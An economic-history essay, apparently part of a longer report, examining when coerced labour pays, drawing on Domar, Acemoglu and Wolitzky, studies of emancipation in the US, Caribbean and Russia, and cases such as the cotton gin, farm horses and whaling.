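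Evidence from Caribbean sugar counts against the claim that steadily refined violence could quadruple output. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in the blog post *Baptism by Blood Cotton*, notes that sugar planters there ran a very harsh gang system before 1800 and appear to have got little or no growth in output per worker from it. If violence had such a large effect on cotton picking, it should have done something similar for sugar. Picking rates in the American South also became more spread out over time, with many people well below the average, which is odd if planters everywhere were learning the same scientific method of driving each worker to the limit.

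A cleaner test would compare picking before and after emancipation, when the seed stayed the same but the owner lost the legal right to whip. Historians disagree about what happened. According to Pseudoerasmus's *The Baptist Question Redux* (2015), Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch dispute that productivity fell at all. The disagreement arises partly because "productivity" can mean output per year, per day or per hour. A family that sends fewer people to the field for fewer hours will produce less cotton in a year even if each person picks just as fast.

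The seeds probably explain most of the fourfold rise, but not why slaves got no benefit from it. A free farmer with better seed might have taken part of the gain as shorter hours. Owners forced slaves to pick until dark, so the better seed produced more cotton instead, and the planters kept the proceeds.

### Domar on free land

Slavery and serfdom have been common, but employers have often relied on wages instead. In a 2014 review of Baptist's book, *The Economist* suggested that better treatment might account for some of the rise in slave productivity. It withdrew the review the next day. Chris Blattman (2014), an economist, replied in a blog post that the reviewer should have read the research on when employers use coercion and how well it works. He wrote that violence works better on people who have very poor alternatives and are easy to control, citing child workers in industrial Britain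 and child soldiers in Uganda.

In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar argued that a farming society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. Suppose a family can harvest 100 bushels on an empty plot. A landowner who wants the family's labour must offer it nearly 100 bushels, or it will leave. If the family produces no more on his land than on its own, he keeps almost nothing. He can live without working only if the state ties the family to his estate or closes off the empty land.

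If the population grows until the land is full, the family has nowhere to go, and one more family on a crowded estate adds only 40 bushels. The landowner can hire it for 40 and collect rent from the rest of the harvest. If 40 bushels is about what a family needs to survive, he gains almost nothing from owning serfs, since he would have to leave them that much anyway. On Domar's theory, forced labour should therefore be common where land is plentiful and people are scarce. The northern United States had free land and free farmers but no leisured class of landowners living off their work, while the South had free land and a planter class that lived off the work of slaves.

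Domar knew that politics could prevent the outcome his theory predicted. Landowners who want serfs need a government willing to enforce serfdom, and the theory doesn't explain when they will get one. He accepted that free land by itself was neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom.

### A model of when force pays

There is also an economic reason to doubt Domar. When workers are scarce, an employer gains more from forcing them, but they also have better places to run to. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects together.

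An employer wants a worker to do a job that succeeds with probability a, which depends on effort. Success brings in goods worth P. The effort costs the worker c(a) in fatigue and pain. The worker's outside option, meaning what they could get by leaving, is worth ū. Before offering any terms, the employer can spend money on what the model calls "guns", g. These could be guards, dogs, or laws against vagrancy. Each unit of g makes refusing the job one unit worse, so the worker will accept terms worth only ū − g:

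expected pay − expected punishment − c(a) ≥ ū − g

The employer pays a wage w if the job succeeds and punishes the worker if it fails. To get effort a, the difference between the two outcomes has to equal c′(a), the cost to the worker of trying slightly harder. Combining these conditions gives the wage, in the case where the employer uses both pay and punishment:

w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g

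Every unit of coercion lowers the wage by one unit. In a numerical example, the worker's effort cost is c(a) = 50a², where a is the probability of success. The worker's outside option is worth $10, and the employer wants an even chance of success, so a = 1/2.

| | No coercion | Coercion makes refusal $20 worse |
|---|---|---|
| Wage if the job succeeds | $47.50 | $27.50 |
| Punishment if it fails | $2.50 | $22.50 |
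| Employer's average wage bill | $23.75 | $13.75 |
| Worker's average welfare | $10 | −$10 |

The employer saves $10, less the price of the guns, while the worker loses $20, of which $10 is wages the employer kept and $10 is additional punishment that benefits nobody. In the full model, too, coercion always lowers total welfare, but an employer will choose it whenever the guns cost less than the wages they save.

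Now take the employer's profit:

profit = a[P − ū + g − (1 − a)c′(a) − c(a)] − cost of g

The employer pays the wage only when the job succeeds. Coercion that lowers the wage by a dollar therefore saves 50 cents on average if the worker succeeds half the time, and 80 cents if the worker succeeds four times out of five. Because hard work makes success more likely, employers who need it gain more from coercion. Coercion also makes hard work cheaper to demand, so economists call the two complements.

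The employer's profit depends on the price of the product, P, and the worker's outside option, ū, only through the difference P − ū. Labour scarcity raises both. It reduces production, which raises P and encourages coercion, as Domar thought. It also gives workers better alternatives, which raises ū and discourages coercion. If P rises by $10, employers will use more coercion if ū rises by $4, but less if ū rises by $14. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also identify another way that scarcity discourages coercion, contrary to Domar. Employers who must buy guns before they find anyone to coerce will buy fewer when workers are hard to find.

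Two other results bear on American slavery. Slaves are worse off when they can be sold, because the owner with the most valuable crop bids highest and also gains most from driving people hard. This fits the sale of teenagers from Maryland to the cotton frontier. Coercion also works less well in jobs that require workers to invest in skills useful only to one employer. Learning the particular ways of a business is harder to force with a whip than picking cotton, which a planter can weigh.

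The model mostly counts against the efficiency claim. If workers' alternatives stay the same, anything that raises the value of what they produce makes coercing them more attractive. Employers give up force out of self-interest when workers can get a better deal elsewhere or when guns become expensive.

### Serfdom after the Black Death

The plague that reached Europe in the late 1340s killed perhaps a third of the population or more but left the land untouched. Peasants became scarce across the continent, so Domar's theory seems to predict more serfdom everywhere. Lords in western Europe tried to impose it. England passed laws to hold wages down and stop workers from moving, but serfdom had largely faded there by 1500. East of the river Elbe, lords in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia tied peasants more tightly to their estates over the following centuries and took more unpaid labour from them.

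As VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts, Michael Postan, and later Douglass North and Robert Thomas, argued that labour scarcity weakened serfdom by improving peasants' outside options, such as taking over a vacant farm or finding work in a town. Robert Brenner replied in 1976 that scarcity couldn't be the explanation because it had preceded opposite outcomes in eastern and western Europe. He attributed the difference to the balance of power between lords and peasants.

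Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model can fit both regions. In the west, a runaway could reach a town, or a lord who was short of tenants and would take him without asking where he came from, so ū rose a great deal. The east had fewer and weaker towns, and its lords had more influence over governments that returned runaways, so the higher value of labour mattered more. But with different assumptions about P and ū, the model would fit the reverse outcome just as easily. A test of the model has to hold the politics fixed and vary the scarcity of labour.

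In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested Domar's argument that scarce labour encourages coercion. They compared 11,349 villages in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, in 1757. The villages shared the same broad institutions of serfdom but had different amounts of land per worker. On balance, lords used more coercion where workers were scarcer. The relationship was much stronger when the analysis included animal labour, and it weakened as land per worker rose. This supports Domar's argument for Bohemia, where the state already backed the lords, and western Europe shows how much that backing matters. But the data cover only one year, and the influence could run the other way, since a brutal lord might have driven people off and left his village short of labour. Russian serfdom, the case that interested Domar most, lasted until 1861.

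### Outside options on the sugar islands

The British Caribbean offers a test that follows the same places over time. Slavery had ended there by 1838, so planters could no longer force anyone to cut cane. But they still owned the estates and had great influence over the colonial governments, and they could make the alternatives to estate work worse, for example by getting the authorities to evict or jail freed people who farmed spare land without a title. In the model's terms, they had lost the right to punish workers on the estate but could still use force against anyone who left.

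Dippel, Greif and Trefler (2020), in *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, followed 14 sugar islands from 1838 to 1913. In a VoxEU column, they explain that they chose very similar islands, which all had British institutions, a history of slavery and a past dependence on sugar. Wages didn't fall when the world price of sugar collapsed over this period, even though a cane cutter's work was now worth less. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (2014), an earlier version of the study, explains that low prices weakened the planters politically and so eased the coercion that had been keeping wages down. Where planters lost power, the authorities jailed fewer people and wages rose.

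By 1913 plantation crops made up only about a quarter of Grenada's exports, and many people there worked for themselves growing other crops. In Barbados, planters still dominated the economy. Over 76 years, wages rose 38 percent more in Grenada than in Barbados, according to the UCLA Anderson Review.

This is the best evidence so far for a link between economic decline and the end of coercion, because a falling market improved the lives of the people planters had been coercing. The improvement came through the planters' loss of political power, and only after Parliament had abolished slavery. But failing estates leave land empty for others to farm, which would raise wages even if local magistrates behaved as before. The fall in imprisonment makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to empty land.

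### Free sugar against slave sugar

British emancipation was also a public test of Smith's view that free workers cost less than slaves. Edward Stanley, the colonial secretary who brought the plan to Parliament in 1833, called it a "mighty experiment". *The mighty experiment* (Drescher 2002) is a history of the contest between free and slave labour in British emancipation. If Smith was right, the sugar colonies should have kept up their output without slaves and undersold rivals who still used them.

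Sugar output and income per head both fell in the British Caribbean after emancipation. Emmer (2004), in *A "Spirit of Independence" or Lack of Education for the Market?*, takes this decline as background to the debate over why freed people left the estates. Sugar output fell by about half in Jamaica, where people could farm for themselves in the mountains and on unused land, but held up in Barbados and Antigua, which had almost no spare land. Domar's theory predicts this pattern well. Freed people left the cane fields or worked in them less where they had other land to farm, and otherwise stayed. Planters elsewhere brought in indentured workers, who kept the estates going through the transition, according to Country Studies' *Caribbean Islands*.

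At first, tariffs protected British colonial sugar from competition with slave-grown sugar. Parliament began to remove that protection in 1846. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, calls the British planters' condition afterwards "desperate" and concludes that slave labour was cheaper than free labour in this case. Sugar growing boomed in Cuba and Brazil, and the slave trade from Africa, which Britain had spent years trying to suppress, revived to supply the plantations there.

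People on both sides of the Atlantic watched the sugar figures. In March 1862, during the American Civil War, a writer in The Atlantic Monthly still called emancipation an "experiment" and granted that one would have expected it to fail economically. Sugar exports were a poor measure of its effects. A Jamaican woman who stopped cutting cane to grow yams and look after her children lowered the colony's exports, and the trade statistics didn't include what she and her family gained. But the British results gave planters in Cuba and Brazil no commercial reason to follow Britain's example.

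## Profitable for owners, costly overall: why slavery lasted

Hornbeck and Logan put a dollar value on what export figures missed about the emancipation of four million people in the United States. They count everything a worker bears as a cost of production, even if nobody pays for it.

### What emancipation was worth

Call the yearly cost that slavery imposed on one person c, and the yearly cost of that person's work to the owner r. The owner's cost has two parts: upkeep, and the return he could have earned by selling the person and investing the money. It also equals the value of what the person produced, because owners bid up slave prices until nobody could make an extra profit by buying one more worker. Freeing one person then yields:

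gain = c − r

In the main estimate, an enslaved person's annual output, r, is $60, of which $30 went to food, clothing and shelter and the owner kept $30. Free people on Southern farms produced about $40 each, so emancipation lowers output by $20 a person. These sums look small because they are averages over men, women and children. Emancipation also lowers the cost of the work to the worker by $380, from the $420 an enslaved person bore to the $40 for which a free person would do it. The net gain is therefore $360 a person, which for four million people comes to $1.44 billion a year, or 35 percent of US GDP in 1860.

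The result depends almost entirely on c, which Hornbeck and Logan estimate in three ways. The narrowest estimate uses the premium for gang work. Landowners offered about two and a half times the normal rate, and two and a half times $40 is $100. A broader estimate adds $80 for the hours outside work, which owners also controlled, for a total of $180.

The broadest estimate starts from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If someone demands at least an extra one and a half years' income to accept an additional 1 percent risk of death per year, economists put the value of a statistical life at 150 times that person's income. For a person with an annual income of $40, that is $6,000, and 7 percent interest on $6,000 is $420 a year.

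| Basis for the cost of enslavement | Yearly cost per person | Gain as a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for gang work | $100 | 3.8% |
| Gang premium plus control of other hours | $180 | 12% |
| Life valued at 100 times a $40 income | $280 | 21% |
| Life valued at 150 times a $40 income | $420 | 35% |
| Life valued at 200 times a $40 income | $560 | 48% |
| Life valued at 150 times a $130 income | $1,365 | 125% |

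The headline range of 4 to 35 percent leaves out the two highest figures. Even the lowest figure equals seven years of technological progress at the pace of the time, and it exceeds Fogel's estimate of the gain from all American railways built by 1890. Hornbeck and Logan added in a 2023 draft that the gains exceeded the estimated costs of the Civil War, although the people who gained were mostly not those who paid for the war.

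Slavery is not wasteful by definition. If owners had been able to extract enough for an average slave to sell for $5,600, instead of the $430 implied by the $30 a year they kept, slavery would have been an enormous theft but not a waste. In the main estimate, however, the owner kept only 7 percent of what slavery cost the enslaved person. Another 7 percent covered that person's upkeep, and the remaining 86 percent benefited nobody.

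### Objections to pricing freedom

David and Temin argued in the 1970s that economists' measures of material well-being can't settle whether slavery lowered welfare. The economist Lawrence White asked in the title of a 2008 article whether economics can rank slavery against free labour. One difficulty is that the monetary value of freedom depends on who owns the person to begin with. An enslaved man with no savings can offer almost nothing for his freedom, so it appears to be worth little when measured by what he could pay. Once free, he might refuse any sum to return to slavery. Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge this, and add up dollar costs and output without claiming to measure total welfare.

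A more specific objection to their use of the value of a statistical life is that it is estimated from choices about small risks, while enslavement was a certainty. The main estimate also sets the cost of a life in slavery equal to that of a death, which treats the enslaved person's remaining life as worth nothing to them. If people would pay half as much to avoid slavery as to avoid death, the yearly cost would be $210, and the gain would be 14 percent of GDP instead of 35. Lowering only the interest rate, from 7 percent to 5, reduces the gain to 23 percent.

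Hornbeck and Logan reply that the figure could just as easily be too low. In interviews, former slaves often said they would rather die than return to slavery, and others described enduring worse than their own death to support their families. The estimate also leaves out the value of freedom to later generations. This evidence makes a very high cost believable, but it can't show whether the right multiple of income is 100 or 200.

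The estimated gain also depends on whose income the method multiplies. Poor people accept less money for a given risk because they are poor, so the method puts a lower monetary value on their lives. Using the national average income of $130 instead of $40 raises the gain from 35 to 125 percent of GDP, even though the conditions of slavery are the same.

Even the lowest estimate may be too high, because it applies the premium for gang work to everyone, including small children and people on farms too small for gangs. But it also leaves out the harm of whipping and of the sale of children. Emancipation was a net gain if slavery cost the average enslaved person more than $60 a year, one and a half times what a free person earned. It would be hard to argue that it cost them less, but the size of the gain is far less certain.

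Almost none of the gain from emancipation would have appeared in the national accounts. Black women's hours of market work fell by 40 to 55 percent after emancipation, and Black men's fell by 15 to 20 percent. Southern farm output fell by about a third between 1860 and 1880, so a planter, or a politician who judged the South by its cotton exports, saw only a decline.

### Land and wages at the border

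Slavery may also have harmed free people, in ways that did show up in prices. Alexis de Tocqueville thought so when he travelled down the Ohio River in the early 1830s, with free Ohio on one bank and slaveholding Kentucky on the other. The soil and climate were the same, yet Ohio looked busier and attracted more settlers.

Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, repeated his comparison with the 1860 census along the whole border, from New Jersey to Iowa. They looked mainly at land because, unlike workers and money, it can't leave a badly run state. Farms on the slave side were worth about 55 percent less per acre. The slave side had about 6 more non-white people per thousand acres but 40 fewer white people, so its rural population was only about half as dense. Owners there had also cleared and improved less of their farmland.

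Controlling for soil, climate, river access and the reach of ancient glaciers made little difference to the results, which suggests that worse land on the slave side does not explain them. When Bleakley and Rhode drew imaginary borders fifty miles to the north or south, the gaps in land values and population mostly disappeared.

Wages were about 10 percent higher on the slave side, but employers would have offered less if the land there had been less productive. Cheap land combined with high wages suggests that free workers wanted extra pay to live in a slave state. Their reasons could have included militia duty, fear of slave revolts, dislike of slavery, or the scarcity of public schools under governments that planters controlled. Migration was consistent with this. Among household heads who had moved to the border counties from slave states further away, and who presumably knew what slavery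 was like, 59 percent settled on the free side.

This explanation accounts for much of the gap in land values. Bleakley and Rhode calculate that the higher wages alone would have cut land values by 25 to 28 percent. Fewer buildings and less cleared land explain most of the rest. Farm productivity near the border was about 2 to 5 percent lower on the slave side, a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

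*Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?* reaches the opposite conclusion about growth. It argues that slavery supplied cheap farm labour in parts of the South where white Americans preferred not to settle, and it finds that farm values in the slave states fell relative to the national average after abolition. The fall is evidence that landowners had benefited from coerced labour, though the war had also wrecked much of the South. These findings conflict with the border results less than they seem to, because a Mississippi planter's land could lose value when his workers were free to leave even if Kentucky would have been richer had it never allowed slavery. The border comparison is weakest in the cotton belt, where Bleakley and Rhode have no free counties and must extend the trend from further north.

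The biggest Southern landowners had a reason to keep slavery even if it held down land values, because they were also slaveholders, with much of their wealth in people whom they could march to better soil. Gavin Wright has called them "laborlords" rather than landlords. A slaveholder in Kentucky lost a little when his county stayed half empty, but would have lost a great deal if his slaves had gone free. Poorer white farmers had more to gain from abolition, but they could get much of the benefit by moving to Ohio. Many did, which left fewer voters in the slave states with a reason to oppose the planters.

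### Russia after 1861

Output fell when slavery ended in the American South, but it rose when serfdom ended in Russia. The emancipation of 1861 freed more than 20 million serfs owned by private landlords. Other Russian peasants lived on state land and were already formally free, so the two groups can be compared.

Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2018), in *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom*, compared Russian provinces that had many serfs with provinces that had few, before and after emancipation in 1861. If emancipation helped, the provinces with many serfs should have improved more. But landlords might have kept more serfs where farming was already in trouble, so the study also used a difference in serf numbers that had little to do with farming. In the eighteenth century, Catherine the Great seized the Church's estates and made the serfs on them state peasants, which left fewer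 serfs in 1858 in provinces where monasteries had owned many people.

*This land is my land* (2018), published by the American Economic Association, reports that the end of serfdom raised Russian GDP by 17.7 percent in the second half of the nineteenth century, with gains of 16 percent in agriculture and 37 percent in industry. Men born to former serf families after emancipation grew 0.78 centimetres taller than they otherwise would have, a sign that they ate better as children.

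Some of the estimates shrank as the research went on. VoxEU's *Serfdom and Russian economic development* reported that Russia would have been about twice as rich by 1913 if the tsar had freed the serfs in 1820. A later draft, by Markevich and Zhuravskaya (2017), lowered the estimate to about 50 percent richer. That draft also estimated that freeing the serfs increased industrial output by 48 percent and men's height by 1.35 centimetres. The grain estimate changed less, from 16.5 percent in the draft to 15.3 percent in the published version for an average province. This report therefore relies on the grain estimate and not on the estimates for 1913.

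Most of the rise in grain yields after emancipation came within ten years, so better tools or schooling can't be the main cause. Markevich and Zhuravskaya point to the ratchet effect. A landlord could raise a serf's dues whenever he liked, and might do so after a big harvest showed that the serf could pay more, so serfs had reason to hold back. Emancipation fixed the dues, and former serfs could keep whatever they grew beyond them. Yields didn't rise in provinces where landlords had already kept their demands steady. The land reform that followed cancelled almost half the gain, because many village communes periodically redistributed the land and a family that improved its strip might lose it.

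By this evidence, serfdom wasted output as well as lives. Russian Marxists argued that it also came to lose landlords money, and that the serfs were freed for that reason. The historian Mikhail Pokrovskii blamed the rise in grain prices after Britain opened its market to foreign grain. This is an odd argument, since higher grain prices should make the people who grow it more valuable. Evsey Domar and Mark Machina tested the claim that serfdom had become unprofitable in *On the Profitability of Russian Serfdom* (1984), using four theoretical models and estimates of serf prices in different provinces. They found no support for it except in Lithuania.

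Russian serfdom was therefore an inefficient way to produce, but it was still profitable for landlords. A landlord could earn more by taking a large share of a poor harvest than by paying for labour out of a good one. Markevich and Zhuravskaya attribute the timing of the reform to Russia's defeat in the Crimean War.

Supervision probably explains much of the difference between Russia and the American South. A driver on a Southern plantation could see at once when someone hoeing fell behind. A Russian landlord who lived on his serfs' dues had little idea how hard each family worked on its own strips of land, and threats work badly when nobody can see how hard people are working.

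### Adam Smith's puzzle

Adam Smith thought all slave labour was more expensive than free labour, which was about right for grain on Russian estates but wrong for cotton gangs. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that slaves' work appears to cost only their keep but is in the end "the dearest of any". His reason was that someone who can't own property has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible.

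Adam Smith thought slave labour was the most expensive kind, so he had to explain why masters used it. He argued that "the pride of man makes him love to domineer". In his view, people hate having to persuade their inferiors, and will use slaves wherever the law allows and the crop is profitable enough to cover the cost. He thought this was true of sugar and tobacco but not of corn.

Smith's explanation implies that masters gave up income for the pleasure of command. Masters may well have loved to domineer, but the rates of return on American slaves show little sign that they gave up income to do so, and Domar and Machina's results make Smith's explanation unnecessary for Russia.

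In lectures at Glasgow in the 1760s, Smith had offered a more political explanation. Where slave owners make the laws, they won't vote away their own property. The political scientist Barry Weingast draws on those lectures and reads the puzzle as a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because nobody can hold one of them to its promise. (Some writers now apply the same reasoning to AI workers.)

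Suppose a serf grows 100 bushels a year, of which the lord takes 40 and the serf keeps 60. As a free man he would grow 115. He could offer the lord 45 bushels a year for his freedom and keep 70, which would leave both of them better off. But once free, he might move away and stop handing over the grain. If the lord kept enough power to stop him leaving, the lord could also demand 55 of the 115 bushels. Since each has reason to distrust the other, the serf stays a serf and the extra 15 bushels are never grown.

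A few landlords found a way round this. The historian Tracy Dennison studied a large estate owned by the Sheremetevs, one of Russia's richest noble families. The family bound itself to written rules about what it could demand from its serfs. The serfs traded, hired labour and dealt in land, and the family's income benefited. The Sheremetevs had a reputation to protect and an administration able to keep records. Most landlords had neither, and no court would hold them to a promise made to a serf.

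### Why slaves couldn't buy themselves

Weingast's reading works less well for the American South, because it requires freed workers to produce more than they did when enslaved. In Hornbeck and Logan's figures, annual output falls from $60 to $40. If a freed person lived as frugally as a slave, on $30 a year, $10 would be left for the former owner, who had been getting $30. At 7 percent interest, a promise of $10 a year forever is worth $143. The owner could sell the same person for $430, or closer to $750 by another estimate of average prices in 1860.

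So even perfect courts and perfect trust would not have made the bargain workable for most people. The freed person's gain was worth far more than the owner's loss, but it consisted of rest, safety and a family that nobody could sell, none of which could be transferred to the owner. A freed person could raise the other $20 a year only by working at a slave's pace, which meant giving up part of what he was trying to buy.

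Other obstacles stood in the way of people who could have earned enough, such as skilled workers in the towns:

- **They had no wealth.** In the Southern states the law generally treated whatever a slave saved as the owner's property.
- **They had no credit.** A slave had nothing to pledge to a lender except future wages, and once free could leave the state.
- **They had no enforceable promise.** An owner could take a slave's instalments for years and then refuse to free him, and the slave could not sue for breach of contract.

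Some people bought their freedom anyway, usually from owners who chose to honour a private agreement. In Cuba, the law recognised a Spanish custom called *coartación*, which let a slave have a price fixed, pay it in instalments, and hold the owner to it, though the slave still had to earn the money.

Slaves and owners also struck bargains more easily where slaves could threaten to run away. T. Stephen Whitman's history of slavery in Baltimore describes owners who promised freedom after a set number of years in return for steady work. Pennsylvania was close enough to escape to, and slaves who had been promised freedom were less likely to run, so owners gave up the later years of their slaves' labour to secure the earlier ones.

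A third party could pay instead, as when British supporters bought Frederick Douglass's freedom in 1846 for about £150, after he had escaped and become famous. Buying everyone's freedom would have required a government, as when Britain's Parliament compensated its slave owners in the 1830s. At an average price of $750, freeing the four million people enslaved in the United States in 1860 would have cost about $3 billion, nearly three-quarters of a year's GDP, and Wahl's estimate of their market value is higher. Taxpayers would have had to pay, while most of the benefit went to people who couldn't vote.

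### Who paid in the North

The northern states did find terms that owners could accept. Pennsylvania's act of 1780 freed no one who was already a slave. Children born to enslaved mothers from then on would be free, but they had to serve the mother's owner until they were twenty-eight. New York's law of 1799 set the age at twenty-eight for men and twenty-five for women, and New Jersey's law of 1804 set it at twenty-five for men and twenty-one for women.

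Fogel and Engerman worked out who bore the cost in their 1974 article "Philanthropy at Bargain Prices". The owner kept every living slave and lost only the later working years of children not yet born, which were a long way off. At 10 percent interest, a man who earns his owner $100 a year for thirty years from the age of twenty-eight is worth $943 at that age. At his birth, the same income is worth $65, and less after allowing for the chance that he dies young.

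By Fogel and Engerman's estimates for the South, an enslaved child began to earn more than his keep at about nine. Pennsylvania's law then gave the owner nineteen years of the child's work to cover the cost of the first nine. Taxpayers paid very little, and owners lost little. The enslaved bore nearly the whole burden of emancipation, through the children's unpaid service and the parents' slavery for life.

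Some owners gained even more. New York and New Jersey at first let owners hand these children over to the local overseers of the poor, who could board them with the same owners at public expense. This in effect compensated the owners. Others illegally sold people to the South before they could become free.

The North also had fewer slaves to free. The 1790 census counted almost 700,000 slaves in the country, and only about 40,000 of them lived in the northern states. Smith had similarly inferred from the Pennsylvania Quakers' decision to free their slaves that they couldn't have had very many.

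But even an inexpensive plan to end slavery could fail. Delaware bordered the free state of Pennsylvania and had fewer than 1,800 slaves by 1860. In late 1861 Abraham Lincoln drafted a plan to pay Delaware's owners about $400 per slave in federal bonds if the state would end slavery gradually. His allies in the legislature counted votes, found that they would lose, and never introduced the bill. Opponents objected to federal interference and said that emancipation would lead to equality between Black and white people. Slavery continued in Delaware until the Thirteenth Amendment ended it in December 1865, and the owners received no compensation.

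## Does better technology make victims unnecessary?

West expected machines to end slavery and factory farming by doing the victims' work more cheaply. Eli Whitney hoped for something similar when he invented his cotton gin in 1793, but slavery spread across the South instead.

### The cotton gin

While staying on Catherine Greene's plantation in Georgia, Whitney learned that planters couldn't make money from short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew inland. Its sticky seeds clung to the fibre, and a worker needed several hours to clean a pound by hand. Whitney's cotton gin could clean up to fifty pounds a day. According to Prologue Magazine's *Eli Whitney’s Patent for the Cotton Gin* (2004), he thought saving so much labour might end slavery. But the census counted 697,624 slaves in 1790, 1,191,362 in 1810 and nearly four million in 1860. Between 1790 and 1860, the number of slave states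 rose from six to fifteen, according to the National Archives' *Eli Whitney's Patent for the Cotton Gin*.

The cotton gin mechanized cleaning but not field work. Suppose a pound of clean cotton takes two hours of work in the field and eight hours of cleaning, and sells for 20 cents. Each hour of labour then brings the owner 2 cents. If a gin does the cleaning in almost no time, the labour needed for a pound falls by four-fifths, to the two hours in the field, and each hour brings the owner 10 cents, five times as much as before. The price of cotton will fall as planters grow more of it, but an hour of labour would be worth less than it was without the gin only if the price fell below 4 cents.

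The real price of cotton fell much less than that, because British mills with new spinning machines bought most of what the South could grow. Olmstead and Rhode (2010), in *Productivity Growth and the Regional Dynamics of Antebellum Southern Development*, estimate that American cotton output grew sixty-fold between 1800 and 1860. In their earlier study of picking rates, they calculate that the real price fell by 0.5 percent a year, or about a quarter over the whole period. The price of a male slave in his prime rose by 1.9 percent a year from 1804, nearly tripling.

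Those prices are better evidence of growing demand than the census is, because the enslaved population would have grown through births even without the gin. When there are more enslaved people every year and buyers still pay more for each of them, demand must be growing faster than the population.

Whitney probably gets too much of the blame. The historian Angela Lakwete has argued that cleaning cotton was never as severe a bottleneck as is usually claimed. Better seed mattered too. In 1806 a Mississippi planter, Walter Burling, brought seeds back from Mexico City, and his neighbours bred them into the easier-picking varieties behind the rise in picking rates. Like the gin, the new seed raised what an owner could get from an hour of enslaved people's work.

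A rise in the price of a crop can increase demand for slaves without any new machine. When the American Civil War cut off Southern cotton, the price rose and Egyptian landowners planted more. They did not have enough local workers for all the cotton they wanted to plant, and the economist Mohamed Saleh finds that agricultural slavery emerged in Egypt, with slaves imported from Sudan.

These cases suggest that West's argument holds only when technology replaces victims, because technology that raises the value of what they yield harms them. Replacing them is also difficult. Slave prices could fall a long way before owners had any reason to free anyone, so a machine has to do the work for less than it costs to keep the victim.

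### Horses before and after the tractor

West's best example is the horse. Engines increased the demand for horses for most of the nineteenth century before eventually replacing them. Railways brought more goods into towns, and horses had to haul those goods from the station. According to the Victorian Web, the United States had 4.3 million horses and mules in 1840 and 27.5 million in 1910. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900. Some city drivers beat or neglected their animals, according to the American Museum of Natural History's *In The City*, and in 1916 Chicago carted away more than 9,000 carcasses.

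The first petrol tractors didn't replace horses completely either. They were enormous and could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing plants, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. The McCormick-Deering Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, was the first tractor that could do both. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, found that the number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. By 1958 fewer than 3.4 million were left.

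Tractors replaced horses largely because horses were expensive to keep. A grown farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, and between 1880 and 1920 work animals on farms consumed the output of about 22 percent of all harvested cropland in the United States. A tractor burns fuel only when it is running. One study of Southern farms in 1943 found that for some jobs tractors cut operating costs per acre by up to half compared with mules.

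Even so, the switch from horses to tractors took decades. Olmstead and Rhode note that horse and feed prices responded to the spread of tractors, which helps explain why earlier researchers found little difference in cost between the two. A farmer with a cheap horse and cheap hay had less reason to buy a tractor. Slave prices would have adjusted in the same way if a machine had begun to compete with field hands before 1860.

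Farmers cut back on breeding horses and mules before they cut back on working them. The total number of animals peaked in 1918, but the number aged three and over, which did the work, kept rising until 1923, so there must have been fewer young ones. The American slave market showed no such sign of decline in 1860, when even a newborn child still had a positive price.

Many of the horses and mules that tractors replaced were slaughtered. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, reports that about 40 percent of those that disappeared from farms between 1948 and 1958 went to slaughter for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. That comes to some 2.7 million animals. Tractors also freed most of the 80 million acres of pasture that horses and mules had grazed, and farmers used that land chiefly for dairy cows and beef cattle. Some of the suffering that West counts as abolished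 may therefore have shifted to cattle. Brian Tomasik, a writer on animal suffering, argued in a comment on West's essay that avoiding suffering by doing without conscious beings also means losing their happiness.

### Why petroleum didn't save the whales

Kerosene from the Pennsylvania oil wells drilled after 1859 undercut whale oil as a lamp fuel, and *Vanity Fair* printed a cartoon of sperm whales holding a ball to celebrate. People who expect markets to solve environmental problems still say that petroleum saved the whales, a claim the sociologist Richard York rebutted in his 2017 essay "Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales".

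According to York's figures, reported on the environmental website Resilience, crews in sailing ships and rowing boats killed about 300,000 sperm whales worldwide between 1712 and 1899. Industrial fleets killed about the same number between 1900 and the middle of 1962, and about 300,000 more in the next ten years. Clapham (2016) estimates in *Managing Leviathan* that whalers killed 2.9 million whales of all species between 1904 and 2000.

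Fuel made much of this possible. Blue and fin whales had been too fast for rowing boats, but steam-powered ships could catch them, and explosive harpoons killed them more efficiently. From 1925, factory ships hauled whales up a stern ramp and processed them at sea, so fleets could stay in the Antarctic for months without a base on land. One of these ships could process more whales in a day than a nineteenth-century New England crew would catch on a five-year voyage.

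Chemists found that treating whale oil with hydrogen hardened it into a fat for margarine, and in the mid-1930s it made up 37 percent of British margarine. Manufacturers also used whale oil in soap and nitroglycerine. Although kerosene had replaced whale oil in lamps, other technology made whales cheaper to catch and created new demand for them.

Kerosene probably contributed to a dip in the sperm whale catch around 1850, along with the depletion of the old hunting grounds, according to Resilience's *Why Oil Didn't Save the Whales* (2020). If the world had still been lit by whale oil when whalers had steamships, they might have killed even more whales. Kerosene itself was therefore not necessarily bad for whales, but the record is evidence against the idea that a cheap substitute for a victim's main product is enough to protect the victim.

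Substitutes for almost every whale product existed long before 1982, when the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, voted to stop commercial whaling from 1986. Clapham traces the vote to a change in the commission's membership. The United States and Australia had closed their own whaling industries and now favoured conservation. Other countries joined to oppose whaling, which gave the opponents the three-quarters majority they needed. Environmental groups had campaigned for years. This history fits West's weaker argument, that people act on moral concern once doing so requires little sacrifice, better than the idea that whaling simply became inefficient. Norway, Iceland and Japan, which still had whalers to protect, continued at a much smaller scale through loopholes in the treaty.

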